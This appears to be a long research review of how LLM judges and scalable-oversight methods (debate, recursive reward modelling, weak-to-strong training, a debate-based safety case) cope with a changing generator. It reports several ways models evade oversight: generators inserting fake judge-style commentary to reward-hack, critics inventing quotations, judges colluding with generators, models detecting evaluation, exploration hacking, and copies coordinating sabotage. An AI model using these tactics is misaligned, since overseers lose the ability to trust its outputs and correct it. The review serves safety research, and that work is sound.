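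The test can also pass when the estimate is biased. For a yes-or-no judge, $f$ reduces to the conditional estimator, which puts B at 72.8% in the worked example. With 200 labels from B, the test would detect this 2.8-point bias less than one time in five. For an 80% chance of detection, the bias would have to be about 7 points with 200 labels or 15 points with 50. Graded quality scores often vary less than right-or-wrong labels, which makes the test more sensitive. Although the bias in the average is small, the judge's error rate on individual answers from B is more than twice its rate on A. Landesberg and Narayan recommend extra checks within score ranges or user groups when averages are not enough.

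### Putting the new labels to better use

Labels from B can correct an estimate as well as test it. The simplest way is to use the difference estimator with labelled answers from B instead of A, because the average gap between labels and verdicts then describes the right generator. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, analyse a weighted version:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar s_n + \lambda\,(\bar v_N - \bar v_n).$$

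Here $\bar s_n$ is the share of correct answers among $n$ labelled ones, $\bar v_n$ is the share of those $n$ answers that the judge accepts, and $\bar v_N$ is the share it accepts in a much larger unlabelled sample. If the judge accepts a larger share of the labelled sample than of the unlabelled one, the formula lowers the estimate. For any fixed weight $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is.

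The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between labels and verdicts. With unlimited verdicts and the best $\lambda$, using the judge is equivalent to multiplying the number of labels by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimator can do better with the same labels and yes-or-no verdicts, unless it also uses the content of the prompts.

The next table shows how many new labels are needed to estimate the share of correct answers to within about 4 percentage points with 95% confidence, assuming unlimited verdicts. It covers A, B, and the earlier generator whose answers were 95% correct, here called C.

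| Generator | Judge's error rate | Labels without a judge | Labels when they only re-estimate the judge's rates | Labels with the weighted difference estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50% correct) | 7.3% | 625 | 230 | 168 |
| B (70% correct) | 15.9% | 525 | 920 | 334 |
| C (95% correct) | 5.5% | 119 | 202 | 75 |

Moving from A to B roughly doubles the labels the developer needs, from 168 to 334. Those labels would also give a new estimate of the judge's error rate on B, with a standard error of about 2 points. C needs few labels because a share close to 100% varies little from sample to sample. A developer comparing very strong generators would want a much smaller margin than 4 points. The number of labels grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 1 point would take about 16 times as many.

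Re-estimating the judge's rates for the rate-based correction takes more labels on B and C than counting correct answers. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in practice. If a judge's two rates are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to save any labels. Even at 90%, it saves labels only when the share of correct answers is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition, although GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval. The weighted difference estimator avoids this problem because it can ignore the judge by setting $\lambda$ to zero.

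### When the judge is no better than the generator

Evaluation is most valuable for a new model that may be better than any available judge, but this is where a judge saves the fewest labels. Let $b$ be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, and let the judge's agreement be the share of its verdicts that match the ground truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that

$$\text{if}\quad 0.5 \leq \text{agreement} \leq b, \quad\text{then}\quad \rho^2 \leq \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \tau \leq 2.$$

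Under this condition, a judge can replace at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives. This limit holds even at 99% agreement. If the generator and the judge are each wrong 1% of the time, the judge makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find.

The main proof checks every combination of error rates that could maximise the correlation, but a more general version has a shorter argument. Replace each verdict with $r$, the probability that an answer with that verdict is correct. Someone who guessed "correct" with probability $r$ would be wrong with probability $2r(1-r)$. The expected squared difference between $r$ and the true label (0 or 1) is $r(1-r)$, exactly half as much. So if such guesses are wrong at an average rate $e$, the average squared error is $e/2$. The labels themselves have variance $b(1-b)$, and the verdicts can explain only what the squared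 error leaves over:

$$\rho^2 \leq 1 - \frac{e}{2b(1-b)}.$$

Dorner and colleagues show that $e$ is at least $1-b$ when the judge is no more accurate than the generator. Substituting this gives

$$\rho^2 \leq 1 - \frac{1}{2b} \leq \frac{1}{2}.$$

It follows that $\tau$ is at most $2b$. For a generator that is right 90% of the time, the judge's verdicts can make a set of human labels worth at most 1.8 times as many, and this limit approaches 2 only as the generator's accuracy approaches 100%. Generator C meets the condition, since the judge errs on 5.5% of its answers and C errs on 5%. The judge errs less often on C than on A, but its verdicts make the labels worth only 1.6 times as many on C, compared with 3.7 times on A.

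The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. If the judge's error rate is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the generator's, $\tau$ can be at most $2/\varepsilon$. A judge with a tenth of the generator's error rate could therefore multiply the labels by up to 20.

In experiments, LLM judges mostly reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of 2, even when the judge was stronger than the model it judged. Dorner and colleagues used answers from GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to grade other models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The factor exceeded 2 only for the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below 2 when GPT-4 compared chatbot responses on MT-Bench, with human expert judgments as the ground truth. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its final answers made the reduction somewhat larger. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly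 above 2 for Llama 3 70B, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, but the theorem applies to any judge and generator that meet its condition.

The possible saving is even smaller if the judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing answers with its own, and the new generator is right wherever the judge is right. Every wrong answer from the generator then matches a wrong answer from the judge, so the judge accepts it. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\tau$ can't exceed 1.125 in this case, which means the judge saves at most 11% of the labels. Uncorrected verdicts would also reverse the ranking of such generators. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a generator that is right 85% of the time scores 95%, while one that is right 95% of the time scores 85%.

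Larger savings are possible where judging is much easier than answering, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. A developer could also estimate quality separately for each subject, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. This rarely helped on MMLU. When Claude judged GPT-4, the factor exceeded 2 in only 6 of 57 subjects.

The theorem allows for any judge bias on the new generator, B, so it still applies when the developer has old labels from A. Those labels can reduce the number of new labels needed only if the developer assumes that some property of the judge's errors, such as its true negative rate or the function $f$, carries over from A to B. The worked example shows that such an assumption can be badly wrong.

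### Relabelling in practice

Taobao, a Chinese shopping app, uses both LLM judges and human experts in its recommendation system. According to the *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), the system uses language models to infer shoppers' interests, predict what they may want and explain the recommendations. The model that infers interests also trains on its own outputs, so it keeps changing. Experts curated the early training data, cutting one set from 90,000 examples to 19,000. LLM judges later took over much of this filtering, and experts relabel outputs at major version updates. That schedule provides new labels when the generator changes most, but it could miss a change in shoppers' behaviour between updates.

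The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a statistical model that could make such relabelling more efficient. It treats each score as depending on who graded the response, which model wrote it, and features such as its length. It can also include a term for each pairing of grader and generator. For a new generator, that term estimates how much further the judge's scores exceed human scores than they did on older generators. Because the model is Bayesian, it can start from estimates based on earlier generators and update them as new labels arrive. A developer may then need fewer labels if the new generator resembles the old ones, but the estimate will be biased towards the old pattern if it doesn't.

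## How do scalable oversight proposals deal with a changing generator?

Scalable oversight proposals are for cases where people can't tell which of the new generator's answers are right, and so can't correct the judge with new labels. Debate and recursive reward modelling give the judge help from other AI systems, which should improve as the generator does. Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard methods use a limited judge and rely on models generalising well from its verdicts. Online training keeps collecting data from the current generator so that the data don't go out of date.

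### Debate

In debate, two copies of a model argue before a judge, which can be a person or a weaker model, and each copy is rewarded for winning. A generator that makes a subtle mistake faces an opponent that is as capable of finding the mistake as the generator is. The judge only has to assess the flaw that the opponent points out. When a developer replaces the generator with a stronger model, the opponent improves too.

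*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to software. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The generator defends the function by tracing what it does, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a library. Their final disagreement is about which version of the library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code. The debaters follow only one line of argument, but good debaters choose it by anticipating where the others would lead.

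Debate works only if exposing a lie is easier than hiding one, and Shah and colleagues describe this as a major focus of current research. Experiments with language models as judges have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares a simple version of debate with consultancy. In this version of debate, a proposer answers a question, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its answer unopposed. The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone and how many points debate added to the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers.

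| Task | Debater (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

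The last two differences could easily be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the answer much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at this, and the judge verified the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but they suggest that a developer with a new generator could usefully check whether the critic classifies the new answers better than the judge does alone.

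In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct answers about as often as before. This is encouraging because verifiers accept wrong answers more often when the generator is stronger. Rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with fewer model calls.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found no consistent benefit from debate for weaker models. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

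### A debate judge also faces distribution shift

The arguments that a debate judge reads also come from a generator, so the judge's error rate on one set of debaters may not hold for their successors, or for the same debaters after more training.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the judge was a GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on arguments by people and GPT-4 models, but the new arguments came from the much smaller Llama3-8B. The questions were about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. When a single model argued for an answer that was correct half the time, the judge initially sided with it only 36% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that this was because the model was less skilled or because its arguments were unlike those in the judge's training data.

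Training changed the arguments further. The lone model learned to persuade the judge, which sided with it about half the time but became no more accurate. When two models trained to win debates against each other, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the judge never trained on their debates. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. They also tended to do equally well with a different judge, GPT-4o. The lone model's success carried over much less, probably because it had learned to exploit quirks of the judge it trained against.

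Rebuttal seems to have mattered little here. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when two models each argued for one answer without seeing the other's arguments. Much of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both sides.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate under much heavier training. The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the weaker Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but neither the generator nor the judge saw those answers. In the baseline, the judge read the generator's solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, a critic was trained to argue against the solution, and the judge read both the solution and the critique. The same model played generator and critic, so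 improvements in one role could carry over to the other.

Without a critic, the generator soon learned to exploit the judge. It added commentary written to look like the judge's or a critic's words, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included such commentary. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as well correlated with the truth. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%.

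The difference in peak accuracy is small, but a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse. In early experiments, critics that did not train alongside the generator did not improve on the baseline. This supports the idea that the help a judge receives has to change with the generator.

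However, the critic can also learn to fool the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to short responses, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply made the weakened judge nearly as accurate as the stronger judge was without that reply.

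Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false criticisms. Debate can therefore slow the decline in a judge's accuracy, but it adds a second model whose outputs the judge may misjudge. Neither experiment shows how well debate would work on tasks without clear answers, where judges may find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

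### Flaws that neither debater can find

A capable generator could also win with an obfuscated argument, one that contains a flaw neither debater can locate. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater can claim the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that each range contains no actual factor. The opponent knows one of these assertions is false but can only guess which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

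Prover-estimator debate is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step that neither player can find. The prover tries to establish a claim by breaking it into subclaims, and the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one subclaim for the next round and says whether its probability is too high or too low. This continues until the subclaims are simple enough for a person to judge. For example, a prover might claim that a number is prime by dividing the possible factors into 100 ranges and asserting that each range contains no factor. If neither player can tell which range contains a factor, the estimator can give each assertion a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't find a large error in these estimates, so it has little to gain.

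The estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the subclaims are too hard for either of them. An honest prover can win if it can answer all of its own subclaims and the argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most $s\epsilon$, for some fixed $s$. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so $s = 4$. A proof that fails if any of its 50 steps fails has $s = 50$.

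These guarantees may be hard to use in training. With $d$ levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is only $1/s^{d+1}$. With $s = 4$ and five levels, that is 1/4,096, a very small advantage for training to detect. The published version of July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the human judgment in the last round as correct, so the theorem doesn't cover the judge's errors on questions that debaters steer the judge towards.

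### Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, as Shah and colleagues describe it, developers use human feedback to train models on simpler tasks, then use those models to help people judge harder ones. For instance, models that check citations and calculations could help a person assess a research paper, and those assessments could then be used to train a model to write papers. If a new generator takes on harder work, the developer can add another stage of assistance.

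Choosing the simpler tasks is difficult, and mistakes can carry over from one stage to the next. Each helper learns from a reward model with its own error rate, which may change as the helper improves. For example, a helper that has learned to hide calculation errors would mislead people at the next stage.

The most relevant experiments concern written critiques. Shah and colleagues report that critic models have helped people find problems in summaries and bugs in AI-written code. But Elasky and colleagues point out that earlier work also found that larger models write outputs that are harder to criticise, while becoming better critics. Whether oversight keeps up depends on which effect is stronger. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues examined four oversight games. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in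 every game fell as the overseen system became stronger.

### Relying on generalisation

In weak-to-strong generalisation, the developer trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels and hopes that it learns the intended task without the supervisor's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Burns and colleagues as showing that weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities. Developers can encourage this by changing the model's architecture or training method, but Shah and colleagues note that there is no good theory of which changes would guarantee the right result. Success with one generator is therefore limited evidence that the method will work with the next one.

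A strong model trained on a weaker judge's verdicts can correct the judge's occasional mistakes while making its most common mistake worse. The judge in the worked example wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 60% of subtly wrong ones. Suppose a strong model can recognise each kind of answer and learns to predict the judge's most likely verdict. It will accept all correct answers, because the judge accepts 95% of them, but it will also accept all subtly wrong answers, because the judge accepts most of those too. Weak-to-strong training therefore has to favour learning the true rule over accurately copying the supervisor.

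Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a judge on cases that people can check and uses it on harder ones. Shah and colleagues consider this promising but don't expect judges to generalise perfectly to arbitrary questions. The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the size of the input space. Larger language models benefit more from training on examples designed to fool them, but attackers can still find new failures easily. Verifiers also rejected far more correct answers on hard problems than on easy ones, which is another reason for caution.

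Google DeepMind plans to focus on debate. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about improving the oversight signal than about understanding generalisation well enough to rely on it.

### Cheap judges in place of expensive oversight

Even if debate gave reliable verdicts, running a full debate with human judges on every action would cost too much. Shah and colleagues therefore propose using expensive oversight for a limited number of cases and cheaper AI judges for the rest. An AI judge will usually be weaker than the generator and less accurate than the oversight it replaces, so they list several properties it should have.

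A judge could collude with the generator by deliberately ignoring bad behaviour. Developers can reduce this risk by using the previous generation of AI, which they have already aligned, to judge the next. But the judge is then always older than the generator, and Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on older models' responses lose accuracy on newer ones.

Developers can also test for collusion by planting failures in real outputs and checking whether the judge flags them. A colluding judge would have to ignore bad behaviour consistently to let it continue, because catching it half the time would probably be enough to train it away. The planted failures have to look realistic, though, or the judge could flag them and ignore real ones.

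The judge should also detect when it might be wrong, especially on unfamiliar outputs, and request stronger oversight. Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned generator may detect that a judge is assessing it and change its behaviour to exploit this. Calibration on ordinary examples would then be weak evidence of how the judge will perform. Oversight also has to be efficient, spending little effort on harmless actions and more on actions that are important and hard to understand.

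Finally, developers should keep some methods out of training and use them to check the result. If a judge stops finding bad behaviour after training, the generator may have improved or may have learned to hide that behaviour. A tool that was not used in training, such as one that examines the model's internal activity, has a better chance of telling these apart.

Shah and colleagues suggest using failures found during deployment to improve the judges used in training. This would keep the judges' data current, but continual learning for large models is still mostly unsolved. Models can forget what they learned earlier or become less able to learn, and a deployed system can change the data it later learns from. It may be simpler to repeat the later stages of training from an earlier version of the model.

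### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines debate with online training. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system will be safe in its intended setting. In this sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research in an offline datacentre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The sketch focuses on the risk that the agent will sabotage research, for example by faking results.

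The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, so that it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, online training keeps the error rate from rising above a somewhat higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
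4. An agent with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in this setting.

To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive debate that follows every possible argument and has a judge settle every branch. This debate would be wholly impractical to run, but they assume that its conclusions would be mostly true. The developer then has to show that a real debate, which follows a single branch, reaches nearly the same conclusions.

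The third claim concerns the changing generator. Debates evaluate every action and answer during deployment, and the developer retrains the agent on the results every $k$ steps. If the agent gets unfamiliar questions, or starts behaving differently because it detects that it is no longer in training, its new behaviour enters the training data. A certificate, by contrast, stops applying when the generator changes. But this online training corrects mistakes only after they happen, so it is suitable only if they do little harm in the meantime.

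### How much a retraining delay costs

Buhl and colleagues take this low-stakes condition from Paul Christiano's 2021 essay *Low-Stakes Alignment*. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions can do much damage. With a perfect training objective, the goal is for the total value lost, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of the order of

$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

Here $T$ is the total number of decisions, $\rho$ is the most value any single decision can gain or lose, and $k$ is the delay, in decisions, before retraining takes effect. Learning theorists call this kind of limit a regret bound. The setting is low-stakes if $\rho k$, the most damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

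Because of the square root, the bound grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the limit on average loss per decision falls as the system learns. If $\rho$ and $k$ are both 1, the bound is 100 for 10,000 decisions and 1,000 for a million, or at most 0.01 and 0.001 per decision.

A perfect objective would reward exactly the right behaviour, and no real judge does this. Buhl and colleagues give a version for an imperfect objective in a footnote:

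$$O\big(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T\big).$$

The $O$ means the formula leaves out constant factors. The extra term is the loss from mistakes that remain even when the agent plays the debate game well. The table omits the constants and sets $\rho = 1$, so the largest possible loss equals the number of decisions.

| Decisions | Loss from delay, $k = 1$ | Loss from delay, $k = 10$ | Loss from delay, $k = 100$ | Loss from remaining errors, $\varepsilon' = 1\%$ |
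|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a delay of 100 decisions, the bound is vacuous for the first 10,000 decisions, because it would hold even if every one were as bad as possible. Retraining ten times as often reduces the loss from delay to a tenth, but it doesn't reduce the remaining errors, which eventually cause more loss than the delay.

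The formula probably exaggerates the effect of delay. In simple learning problems, a developer could have $k$ separate learners take turns, so that each gets its feedback before its next decision. Each would make $T/k$ decisions, for a total loss of about $\rho k\sqrt{T/k} = \rho\sqrt{kT}$. With a delay of 100 and 10,000 decisions, the loss would be 1,000 instead of 10,000.

A more serious weakness is that the standard proofs of such bounds assume a convex loss, which has no poor local minima where training could get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound is a reasonable target for them but isn't proven.

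### When the judge is systematically wrong

The main objection to this plan is that online training collects new outputs but keeps using the same source of verdicts. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out over many examples, systematic errors in the verdicts persist, and each round of retraining rewards the agent for exploiting them. If a judge accepts every answer that uses a certain trick, as in the earlier example, more frequent retraining could teach the agent the trick sooner.

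The second claim in the sketch is therefore much stronger than a claim about a measured error rate. The limit $\varepsilon'$ has to hold in every approximate equilibrium of the game, including those in which the agent has found the judge's blind spots. A developer can't establish that it does by testing the judge on outputs from early in training.

Buhl and colleagues respond by requiring a limit on the judge's systematic error over the questions it will actually have to settle. People can't judge every debate, so the sketch uses a model that simulates their judgments. The developer has to limit both people's errors and the simulation's differences from their judgments. If people are systematically wrong on 2% of the relevant questions and the simulation differs from them on 3%, the simulated judge could be wrong on up to 5%.

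The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments, where human bias may be harder to avoid. Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating people's errors in trial debates on subjects with known answers, but acknowledge that the results may not apply to other subjects. When the generator changes, better debaters may also lead judges to questions that the trials did not include.

In the sketch, the developer treats each remaining error as if a highly capable adversary had chosen it, then estimates how many bad actions, $Z$, the agent would need to sabotage the research. The setting is safe if the agent can't take $Z$ bad actions before the datacentre resets. A version of the agent trained to check papers also debates the final paper $n$ times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. As with other stacked checks, repeating the debate helps less if the same flaw fools the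 judge each time.

An average error rate may not be enough to support this argument. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.5%, or 5 errors per run on average, and sabotage would take 50 errors in one run. If errors were independent, a run with 50 would be practically impossible. But an agent that made no errors in nine runs and 50 in the tenth would have the same average. Resetting the datacentre prevents the agent from carrying plans between runs, but copies of the same model might still coordinate by misbehaving on the same kind of occasion. Buhl and colleagues recognise that such coordination would undermine the argument.

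They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch. One major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn high rewards so that training can't reinforce them. A developer would need evidence that the model isn't doing this, and nobody knows how to get robust evidence. Better exploration would help only if the judge's rewards were sound.

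Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human input to be among the hardest parts of the case, and it is unclear how low systematic error would have to be. They also leave open whether ordinary training can reach the required equilibrium and whether real research questions are stable enough for prover-estimator debate. A paper could mislead its readers using only true statements, and a debate about whether each statement is true might not reveal this.

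### High-stakes decisions

Online training can't protect against a mistake that causes unacceptable harm before the next update. If one bad action is enough to cause such harm, $Z$ is 1. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of error, has a 99.3% chance of making at least one mistake. The sketch's worst-case count includes every mistake, even though not all of them would be catastrophic, so the fourth claim fails.

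The third claim fails too, because the developer can no longer wait to correct the agent with deployment data. An agent might behave well throughout training and wait for a rare opportunity to do serious harm. To rule this out, the developer would need evidence about how the agent will behave in new situations, which online training was supposed to make unnecessary.

Buhl and colleagues suggest two approaches. First, the developer could apply debate and training to candidate actions before the agent carries any out. The agent could propose several actions, and the system could reject those judged harmful in debate. This would prevent some mistakes instead of correcting them afterwards, but flaws would still get through if the judge was fooled. Second, they hope that methods developed to detect exploration hacking, which find situations in which a model would misbehave, could also produce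 realistic tests of high-stakes decisions. They are far from confident that either approach will work.
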